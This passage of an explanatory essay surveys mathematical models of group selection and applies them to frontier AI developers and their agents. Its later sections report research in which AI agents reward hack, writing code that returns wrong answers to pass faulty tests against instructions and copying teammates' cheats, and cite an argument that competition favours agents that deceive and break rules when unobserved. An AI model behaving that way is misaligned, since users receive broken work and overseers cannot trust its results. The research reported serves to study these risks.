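W* closely resembles the continuum threshold, λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)]. Both divide an individual's gain from defecting by a group's gain from cooperation. In W*, the ratio (n − 1)/(m − 1) replaces θ, so the threshold depends on group size and group number instead of the scarcity of nearly pure groups. Unlike λ*, W* also depends on π(0), as the 2006 condition does. With the textbook payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and ten groups of ten, W* is 0.75. If a cooperator facing a defector gets −3 instead of 0, W* doubles to 1.5, while λ* stays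 at θ. The two thresholds are not interchangeable, because W depends only on the relative intensities of selection, while λ also depends on how often groups reproduce.

For the donation game with equally intense selection at both levels, the corrected formula gives the condition already stated for a giver that shares in the benefit:

b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1)

For groups of ten, this condition, which the appendix does not contain, compares with the other versions as follows:

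| Number of groups m | Giver gets nothing back (2006) | Giver shares in the benefit, with m − 2 as printed | Giver shares in the benefit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no benefit is enough | no benefit is enough | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Whether two groups can ever be enough therefore depends on a modelling convention, namely whether the giver shares in the benefit. Letting it share suits a public good that its producer also uses, such as pyoverdine, while the 2006 convention suits help that can only go to others. Even when the giver shares, two groups favour cooperation only if b/c > n, or b/n > c, which means that the cooperator's own share of the benefit must exceed its cost. The cooperator then gains overall, and a defector does better only because it gets the same benefit without the cost. With three groups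 of ten, the cooperator's own share must still cover 55% of the cost.

Meeting the condition also doesn't make cooperators likely to take over. Two groups of five with b = 5 and c = 0.5 have a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, and the condition requires only 5. But at w = 0.1, a cooperator's chance of taking over is only 1.28 times a defector's.

### Equations that keep chance

In Luo and Mattingly's first limit, the continuum equation, drift disappears while the strength of selection stays the same. In their second limit, selection weakens at the same rate as drift. The defector's advantage s shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the advantage a of all-cooperator groups shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the ratio n/m approaches a fixed value.

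The behaviour in this limit depends on the sizes of the products ns and ma, where ma is the number of groups times their advantage, as in the rule of thumb. The distribution of groups now changes at random instead of following a single path, and is described by a Fleming–Viot process. When time is measured on the scale of drift within groups, the strength of drift among groups is proportional to n/m and to how often groups reproduce. Drift among five groups of 100 is therefore a hundred times as strong as drift among 500 groups of 100 that reproduce equally often.

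Without mutation, every finite population eventually consists of a single type, so the steady mixture that Luo and Mattingly's first limit, the continuum equation, predicts above λ* cannot be permanent in a finite population. They sketch an argument, without a full proof, that a population with many large groups stays close to that mixture for a long time, and that this time grows without limit as groups become larger and more numerous. A population with few groups may not stay close to it for long.

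Aurélien Velleret analysed a case between the two limits in *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach*. Chance affects what happens within each group, but there are so many groups that its effects among them average out. If a group does better the more cooperators it contains, all-cooperator groups eventually take over from any starting point except pure defection, however large a defector's advantage is. This happens because drift always turns some mixed groups into all-cooperator groups, and with infinitely many groups even a tiny fraction is enough to start the takeover.

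A finite population may have no such group, because any type of group that is present must make up at least 1/m of the groups. Suppose that half of each group cooperates and that defectors reproduce 5% faster. Without competition among groups, a group of ten becomes all cooperators 44% of the time, a group of 100 about 8% of the time, and a group of 500 about once in 200,000 times. A thousand groups of 500 would probably produce no group made up entirely of cooperators.

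Velleret tested this weakness by setting very small shares to zero in the numerical solutions. When drift within groups was weak, the takeover could be delayed or fail to occur, even with a cut-off of 10⁻²⁰. The takeover was much more robust when drift was stronger. In some of those solutions, groups that started near an even mixture first moved towards defection, then back towards cooperation once they differed enough for competition between groups to have an effect. The numerical method was fairly coarse, and Velleret planned further simulations to find out when the prediction holds for finite populations.

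Drift within groups can also let average group success exceed that of an all-cooperator group, the limit set by the shadow of lower-level selection. Two of Velleret's results together imply that the population settles above this limit if a mixed group does best and group competition is strong enough. With drift, some groups regain cooperators by chance, so a lasting line of groups can stay near the best mixture indefinitely and no longer has to descend from groups near full cooperation. This is an advantage of small groups, but it also assumes a very large number of them.

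### Twenty-five groups in the snowdrift game

McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model*, simulated a fairly small number of groups whose members play the snowdrift game. In this game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers on their way home. Getting home is worth b, and clearing the snow costs c, which the drivers split if both shovel. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. Unlike in the donation game, a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. In a very large group, cooperators and defectors therefore coexist, with cooperators making up (b − c)/(b − c/2) of the group.

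In a finite group, chance eventually eliminates one of the two types. McLoone and colleagues found that in a large group, cooperators almost certainly take over in the end from any mixed starting point if c/b is below about 0.796, and almost certainly die out if it is above. At c/b = 0.75, cooperators in a large group hover around 40% until a rare run of luck eliminates one type. They are still the likely winners, because such a run is more likely to end in full cooperation than in none. In large groups, this can take far longer than any period of practical interest.

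The simulations of the two-level model covered shorter periods, about 100 generations of individuals and 20 of groups. Each had 25 groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 members, and all groups started with 10% cooperators. In groups of 10, cooperation rose above the level expected in a very large group at all three cost-to-benefit ratios tried (c/b = 0.25, 0.67 and 0.9). In groups of 100, the rise was clear only at the lowest ratio, and in groups of 1,000, cooperation stayed close to the expected level.

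McLoone and colleagues note that having only 25 groups weakens group selection, and they chose the number deliberately so as not to favour cooperation. The rule of thumb suggests how much it matters. In this game a group's success is proportional to 2x − x², where x is its share of cooperators, so one can compare an all-cooperator group with a group at the expected level:

| Cost-to-benefit ratio c/b | Expected share of cooperators in a very large group | Advantage of an all-cooperator group over such a group | 25 times the advantage |
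|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 34% | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 203% | 51 |

Twenty-five groups are plenty when cooperation is costly, because groups with the expected level of cooperation then do badly. At the lowest cost, an all-cooperator group has so small an advantage over the others that chance determines which groups spread. The rise in cooperation at that cost probably comes mostly from events inside the groups.

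In further simulations, each group had its own cost of cooperating, which its copies inherited. Cooperation then exceeded the expected level for every group size, including 1,000. Groups with low costs had more cooperators and spread at the expense of the others. Group selection can therefore work in large groups without much drift if the cost of cooperating differs persistently between groups.

### Competing with the group next door

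In the models described so far, a copy of a successful group could replace any other group. Neighbouring groups often compete more than distant ones, and *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) shows that this can make cooperation much harder. If groups spread locally, a cooperative group tends to have cooperative neighbours, so it competes mainly against other strong groups. When it wins, it often replaces cooperators with cooperators. Biologists already knew this cancellation effect from individuals who help their relatives and then compete with them for space.

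In the model, m groups of n members form a ring. At each step, an individual reproduces within its group, two members of neighbouring groups trade places, or a whole group copies itself. A cooperator's cost c reduces only its own chance of reproducing within its group, while the benefit b raises the group's chance of copying itself. Under local competition, the copy replaces a neighbouring group. Under global competition, a random group disappears, the groups in between move over by one place, and the copy settles beside its parent. Groups end up next to their relatives in both cases, but they compete with those relatives only under local competition.

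Let r₀ be the relatedness between members of a group, counting each individual's relatedness to itself, and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. If an individual is as likely to die through the reproduction of another member as through the copying of a group, the weak-selection conditions of Akdeniz and van Veelen simplify to

- global competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀
- local competition: b/c > m/(m − 1) × (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁)

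The r₁ in the second denominator is the cancellation effect. Local competition also raises r₀ a little, which helps cooperation, but not by enough to compensate. Akdeniz and van Veelen present the thresholds as graphs. Solving their model for groups of ten, with one step in ten a trade of members, gives:

| Number of groups m | Required b/c without migration | Required b/c with migration, global competition | Required b/c with migration, local competition |
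|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Ratios below 1 can be enough because a cooperator's cost does not lower its group's success in this model. Without migration, the threshold is (n − 1)/(m − 1), the same ratio as in W*.

With two or three groups, local and global competition are identical, since every group is next to every other. With five groups the two thresholds differ by only about 10%, but with fifty the local threshold is four times the global one. Local competition therefore removes much of the advantage of having many groups. Going from ten groups to fifty cuts the required ratio by three quarters under global competition, but by less than a third under local.

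The difference also disappears when there is no migration, or when groups become uniform long before they compete, as in the 2006 model. In a ring of uniform groups, competition changes the number of cooperative groups only where a cooperative group borders a selfish one. There, the more successful group replaces the other f times as often as it is replaced. A takeover is therefore as likely as under global competition, but it takes longer.

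This matters for field studies of group selection. Researchers usually estimate the fraction F of the variance that lies among groups and apply the condition CF > s(1 − F), which also led to Kimura's threshold. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that this condition assumes global competition, so it makes cooperation look easier than it is if groups mainly compete with their neighbours. A proper estimate would also require the composition of neighbouring groups and the relatedness between them. One example of local competition is the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile and whose feuds are mostly between direct neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect examples of truly global competition to be much harder to find.

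### When groups exploit one another

Cooperative groups in the models above always have an advantage over selfish ones. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) removed that advantage by letting groups play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and a group's degree of cooperation is the average of its members'. A group is put at a disadvantage by its own cooperation and benefits only from that of its neighbours. If any group could play against any other, selection would work against cooperation both within and between groups.

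The main simulations used 1,000 groups of about 100 members in a ring, with b = 2.5 and c = 1. When a group split, its members divided at random between two new groups, one of which replaced a neighbour. Whether cooperation survived depended on where selection acted:

| Choice from the whole ring | Choice between the two neighbours | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A successful group splits | It replaces a random neighbour | disappears |
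| A successful group splits | It replaces the less successful neighbour | can persist |
| A random group splits | It replaces the less successful neighbour | can persist |
| An unsuccessful group dies | A random neighbour fills the place | disappears |
| An unsuccessful group dies | The more successful neighbour fills the place | can persist |
| A random group dies | The more successful neighbour fills the place | can persist |

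Cooperation required selection between the two neighbours, but not selection across the whole ring. When a successful group replaced a random neighbour, cooperation disappeared even without any selection inside groups.

A simplified case with only all-cooperator and all-defector groups shows why. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, a cooperative group earns 1.5 between two cooperative groups but only 0.25 at the border with selfish ones. A selfish group earns 1.25 at the border and nothing between two selfish groups. If groups that split replace a random neighbour, the cooperative groups that split most often only replace other cooperative groups, because they are surrounded by them. At the border, selfish groups earn more than cooperative ones and so replace them more often than the reverse. Cooperation can spread if each group that splits replaces its less successful neighbour instead. A cooperative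 group at the border then replaces its selfish neighbour, which earns 1.25, rather than its cooperative neighbour, which earns 1.5. A selfish group at the border also replaces its selfish neighbour, which earns nothing, rather than its cooperative neighbour, which earns 0.25. Cooperation therefore advances, provided that b is more than twice c.

The best rule for choosing a group from the whole ring depended partly on whether a death or a split came first. When an unsuccessful group died first, a completely random choice always gave the most cooperation. When a group split first, a random choice was best if selection within groups was weak or groups split very unevenly. Otherwise, a moderate preference for successful groups was better. More uneven splitting raised cooperation by making groups differ more, but could not sustain it when the choice between neighbours was random. The pattern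 also held in runs with a higher benefit (b = 4.5) on a square grid of 2,500 groups with four neighbours each, where average cooperation settled at 0.59 or 0.51, depending on the strength of selection within groups.

Local competition thus hinders cooperation in one model and helps it in the other because cooperation has different effects in the two models. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, cooperation makes a group stronger against every rival, so a group is worse off when its neighbours cooperate too. In the model of Ispolatov and colleagues, cooperation helps neighbouring groups and weakens the group that provides it, so cooperative groups can prosper only next to each other. That requires enough groups for some of them to have no selfish neighbours. In a ring of three, every group borders both others, and a selfish group always earns more than a cooperative one.

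## 2023 to 2026: what a handful of frontier AI developers implies

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, are so few that their exact number matters. That number depends on how they are defined. California's law SB 53, for example, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

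A political criterion gives a similar number. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists those of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the executives who met Trump. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and Microsoft is missing. Only four companies appear on both lists, and neither list names a Chinese developer. Six is a reasonable working figure, with four and eight as plausible limits.

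Counting frontier developers by computing power alone will become less useful. One developer can train many models above a fixed threshold, and as computing power grows, a model can pass that threshold without being near the frontier. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, cites a projection of about ten models above California's computing-power threshold by 2026. An analysis on the legal site JD Supra cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

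### Group selection in research on AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive, gain power and ignore constraints. An agent willing to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it tends to do better. Hendrycks considers group selection as one of several mechanisms that might make AI altruistic, but doesn't calculate when it would prevail.

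Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish two kinds of selection. Training adjusts a single model, much as an organism develops. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which models people use, ban or copy, which is closer to natural selection. One of their case studies is an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which AI agents played a game where they could give to one another, and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Agents built on Claude kept cooperating at rates of 80 to 90%, while those built on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined. Selection acted on individual agents, and no groups competed.

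*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) comes closest to the mathematics of multilevel selection. It extends the Price equation to firms that contain both people and AI agents, with separate terms for selection among firms, among the people in a firm and among its AI agents. Two further terms describe how the success of one type varies with the performance of the other. Like the original, the extended equation describes a single step, and it includes neither the number of firms nor the number of agents in each.

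No published work appears to apply the thresholds for group size and group number to AI developers. The calculations below are new, and they depend on the large assumption that the formulas can be mapped onto AI developers.

### Developers as groups, AI agents as members

Suppose six developers each run 1,000 AI agents. A cooperative agent gives up some of its success to help its developer's other agents, for example by using computing time to check their work. The 2006 rule, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), then requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 251. But if the 1,000 agents are copies of four models that vary independently, n is 4 instead of 1,000 and the threshold is only 2.

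The difference arises because the rule defines a member as anything that can change on its own and leave copies of itself. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so retraining changes them all at once, and an uncooperative copy has no separate line of descent.

Copies can still differ in other inherited ways. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives. New agents inherited altered versions of older agents' prompts, and the populations evolved. If each of four models runs under 20 separately inherited prompts, n is 80. The required ratios are then:

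| Independently varying members per developer | 4 developers | 6 developers | 8 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 41 | 21 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 251 | 168 |

The threshold varies by a factor of more than a hundred depending on what counts as a member, but by a factor of three at most depending on the number of developers. The choice between versions of the rule also matters less than the definition of a member. With six developers, the thresholds for 4 and 1,000 members are 1.4 and 112 if unsuccessful groups are more likely to disappear. They are 1.6 and 201 if disappearance is random but cooperators share in the benefit they provide.

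There is no agreed way to count members. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models copies from the same lineage as acting independently while facing the same environmental shocks. It acknowledges that real copies may coordinate and the organisations that develop and deploy AI may determine which lineages spread.

Meeting the threshold would not make cooperation likely to win. Because of group-level drift, a developer that is 10% more successful than each of its five rivals takes over only 21% of the time, compared with 17% if it had no advantage.

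### Developers as members, countries as groups

Now suppose the developers are the members and two countries are the groups. A cooperative developer bears a cost to help the other developers in its country, perhaps by publishing a method it could have kept secret. With only two groups (m = 2), the 2006 rule can never be met, however large the benefit and however few developers each country has.

This result depends on the exact rule. Suppose each country has three developers. If the less successful country's industry is more likely to disappear, a ratio above 4 is enough. If disappearance is random but the cooperative developer shares in the benefit it provides, a ratio above 3 is enough. Under the original rule, a third country with three developers would lower the threshold from infinity to 4.

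But none of these versions describes competition between countries well, because they all require one country's industry to vanish and half of the other's to take its place. A country that falls behind in AI usually keeps its developers, and its government can subsidise them or change the rules they work under. So although the impossibility result shows that this kind of selection can't produce cooperation between two groups, it is no reason to expect developers in the same country to fail to cooperate, since they can also sign contracts or obey a common law.

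### Whether successful developers replace failed ones

Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment with the kind of replacement that the models assume. Their agents solved arithmetic problems for payment. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and an agent with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents took its place. In eight of the ten runs of one market, all 20 agents remaining after 25 rounds were descended from a single founder.

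Developers do not turn over like this. The nearest documented event is people leaving one company to found another. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, says that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and other former senior Google employees founded a company that raised $1.2 billion. This resembles a group splitting, but Google did not divide in half, the new company did not replace a failed developer, and its founders are free to work differently from Google.

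A successful developer can also grow instead of splitting. *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought stock market listings to raise more capital. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.3 trillion. The 2006 model caps group size, but if a developer uses its success to run more independently varying agents, n rises, and so does the threshold for cooperation.

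None of these sources gives a rate at which developers replace one another. Under rare splitting, that rate affects only the pace of change. If a developer lasted ten years before a copy of another replaced it, a takeover among six developers by luck alone would take 50 years on average. Hendrycks expects many generations of AI agents to pass in a short time, so selection among them could be far quicker.

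A developer can be replaced without going bankrupt, however. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. If these models are read as describing cultural evolution, a developer that adopts all of a rival's practices has become a copy of that rival, though the company survives. Replacement by copying could happen much faster than replacement by company failure. But developers usually copy one practice at a time, and they have more reason to copy what sells than what makes agents cooperate.

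### Whether the market rewards cooperation

Selection among developers favours cooperation only if developers with more cooperative agents are also more successful, which the Price equation expresses as a covariance between cooperation and success. The available evidence covers only success. *An update on AI's most important number* (Bye, 2026) examines how quickly Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are growing, and stock prices reflect expected profits, but neither measures how the agents inside a company treat one another.

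Pilgrim and colleagues show why one can't assume that commercial success and good behaviour go together. They compared two markets, each in ten runs of 25 rounds. Both paid the same amount for every answer. One fined agents for wrong answers. The other charged them for every token, a short piece of text, that they produced. They also ran a neutral condition in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of random agents. The average results were:

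| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though no one paid agents for wrong answers. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selection for cheaper agents also favored less accurate ones. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

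The neutral condition matters because the model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their experiment could not separate selection from such a tendency. The neutral condition lets Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy, and part of the rise in the first market, to selection.

Cooperation among a developer's agents could suffer in the same way as accuracy did. If agents use tokens to check each other's work and customers choose mainly on price, competition among developers would work against cooperation. The b in the formulas is then small or negative for the group, and adding developers would not help. If customers can see and value the better results, b could be large.

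### Staff moves, distillation and shared methods

Migration between developers takes several forms. Employees change jobs and take their working habits with them, and developers adopt methods that others publish. Developers also use distillation, training a model on another model's output, which can transfer some of that model's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues also note that different models' training data overlap heavily, which makes the models alike from the start.

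For six developers, the longer form of the 2006 condition with migration gives these thresholds:

| Migrants per developer lifetime z | Required b/c, 4 members each | Required b/c, 1,000 members each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 251 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 253 |
| 5 | 13 | 259 |
| 10 | 44 | 267 |
| 16 | no benefit is enough | 276 |

Migration therefore harms cooperation most under the mapping that makes cooperation easy. One distilled model makes up a quarter of a developer that has only four independently varying models, whereas one new agent among a thousand hardly matters. In the four-model case, if distilled models kept their cooperative or uncooperative behaviour, one a year for ten years would raise the threshold from 2 to 44.

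The need for strong boundaries also appears in a model of people who use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who learn skills from one another. Some use AI for suggestions but do the work themselves, while others let AI produce most of the work. Letting AI do the work gives better results at first, but it makes everyone's results more alike, leaving the group fewer exceptional ones to learn from. In a single mixed population, letting AI do the work became the dominant behavior. When the people belonged to three groups, using AI only for suggestions could become dominant instead, but across 100 runs it did so reliably only if more than about 90% of learning took place within groups.

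Zhong and colleagues conclude that policy should preserve the boundaries between organisations and the diversity of AI models. Their model concerns users of AI rather than developers, and they concede that it lacks strong empirical support. In it, people are more likely to copy someone with better results, whatever their group. The formula for z leaves out this selective copying because it treats migrants as a random sample of their group. Developers can choose what to adopt. If they mostly adopted methods that make agents more cooperative, their exchanges would spread cooperation and the table would be far too pessimistic.

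### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Selection within a group can act through imitation as well as through births and deaths. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

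Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the task, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

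Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a single line telling team members that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

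| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents could still copy a rejected cheat because its method worked. Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled one.

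Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Differences between problems may explain some of that gap, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another problem.

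Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and all used programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other models or tasks.

These experiments test the spread of behaviour by imitation but not competition among groups, since no team grew, split or replaced another because of its results. They also do not measure b or c. A cheating agent breaks a rule that protects the user, which is different from taking help from teammates without giving any.

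They do bear on two quantities in the formulas. Agents with identical parameters behaved differently depending on what they had seen, so a thousand copies of one model do not always count as a single member. Behaviour can also pass through a shared record in one round, much faster than a model can be retrained. However, when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the effect of having seen a cheat nearly disappeared, with 39% cheating on a new problem compared with 32% without that history. How long the behaviour lasts therefore depends on what the agents' memory retains.

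### Design and regulation in place of blind selection

The formulas assume that nobody chooses which behaviour spreads. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the alternative a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Developers that train, test and withdraw their own models are much closer to breeders. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the same work, notes that AI can also improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

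A breeder can change the threshold by imposing a penalty F on every defector. The cost c in the 2006 rule then becomes c − F, because the penalty lowers both a defector's advantage inside its group and the success of groups of defectors. With b = 5 and c = 0.5, cooperation among 1,000 independently varying agents at each of six developers requires F to exceed 0.48, or 96% of the cost. With four members per developer, no penalty is necessary. With two countries as groups, F must exceed the whole cost. Each developer then does better by cooperating, so competition between the countries is no longer needed.

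Such a penalty only works on defection that somebody detects. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because people must judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The philosopher Maarten Boudry had objected that they overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but point out that regulators cannot measure when a system has moved from one to the other.

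For developers as members of a country, the penalty would have to come from outside. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it penalises violations. The accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. In the formula, a promise without a penalty leaves F at zero, unless customers or investors punish those who break it. Hashim and colleagues report that California has since proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state laws that have passed mostly reflect what the industry already does. Such laws can stop a developer from dropping a precaution but add little pressure to adopt a new one.

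### Why more developers can also mean more danger

So far, additional developers have made cooperation easier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, m teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is s, it succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

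A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also runs the added risk whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in m. The gain and the loss balance at

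s = µ / (e × m)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so each additional team raises it once safety is less than complete. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, six teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, six teams |
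|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 76% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 72% | 9.7% | 25% |

At µ = 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions, and six teams are always more dangerous than two. At µ = 5, capability matters more. If teams know only their own capability, six are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Developers publish many of their models' test results, so the last row is probably closest to their present situation. In that row, more teams always mean more danger.

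The race model and the 2006 rule are consistent because they describe different kinds of cooperation. In the 2006 rule, agents help other agents of the same developer, and a developer whose agents cooperate gains another rival with each additional developer. In the race, a team cooperates by taking precautions, which also protect its rivals. No group of careful teams competes with a group of reckless ones, so all the teams are effectively members of a single group. An additional developer therefore increases the number of groups, m, when cooperation is among one developer's agents, but increases group size, n, when cooperation is restraint among developers.

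A merger makes cooperation inside a developer harder but reduces the risk of disaster in a race between developers. Suppose six developers, each with four independently varying models, merge into three with eight models each. The threshold for cooperation inside a developer rises from 2 to 9. In the race with µ = 1, e = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations and building trust between them, which lowers e without reducing the number of developers.

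For people outside the companies, restraint between developers probably matters more than cooperation within each one. Hendrycks warns that group selection promotes "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", and compares it to chimpanzees that help their own troop and attack others. Groups of AI agents that include humans would have an advantage only while the humans contribute something. The shadow of lower-level selection limits how well competing groups can do on average, but it concerns only the groups' own success, not the effects on everyone else.

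Vaid's faulty tests are a small example. If developers competed on how many tests their agents' code passes, a team whose agents shared cheats that worked would outperform an honest team. The cheating agents would be helping one another, but their team's customers would receive code that gives wrong answers.
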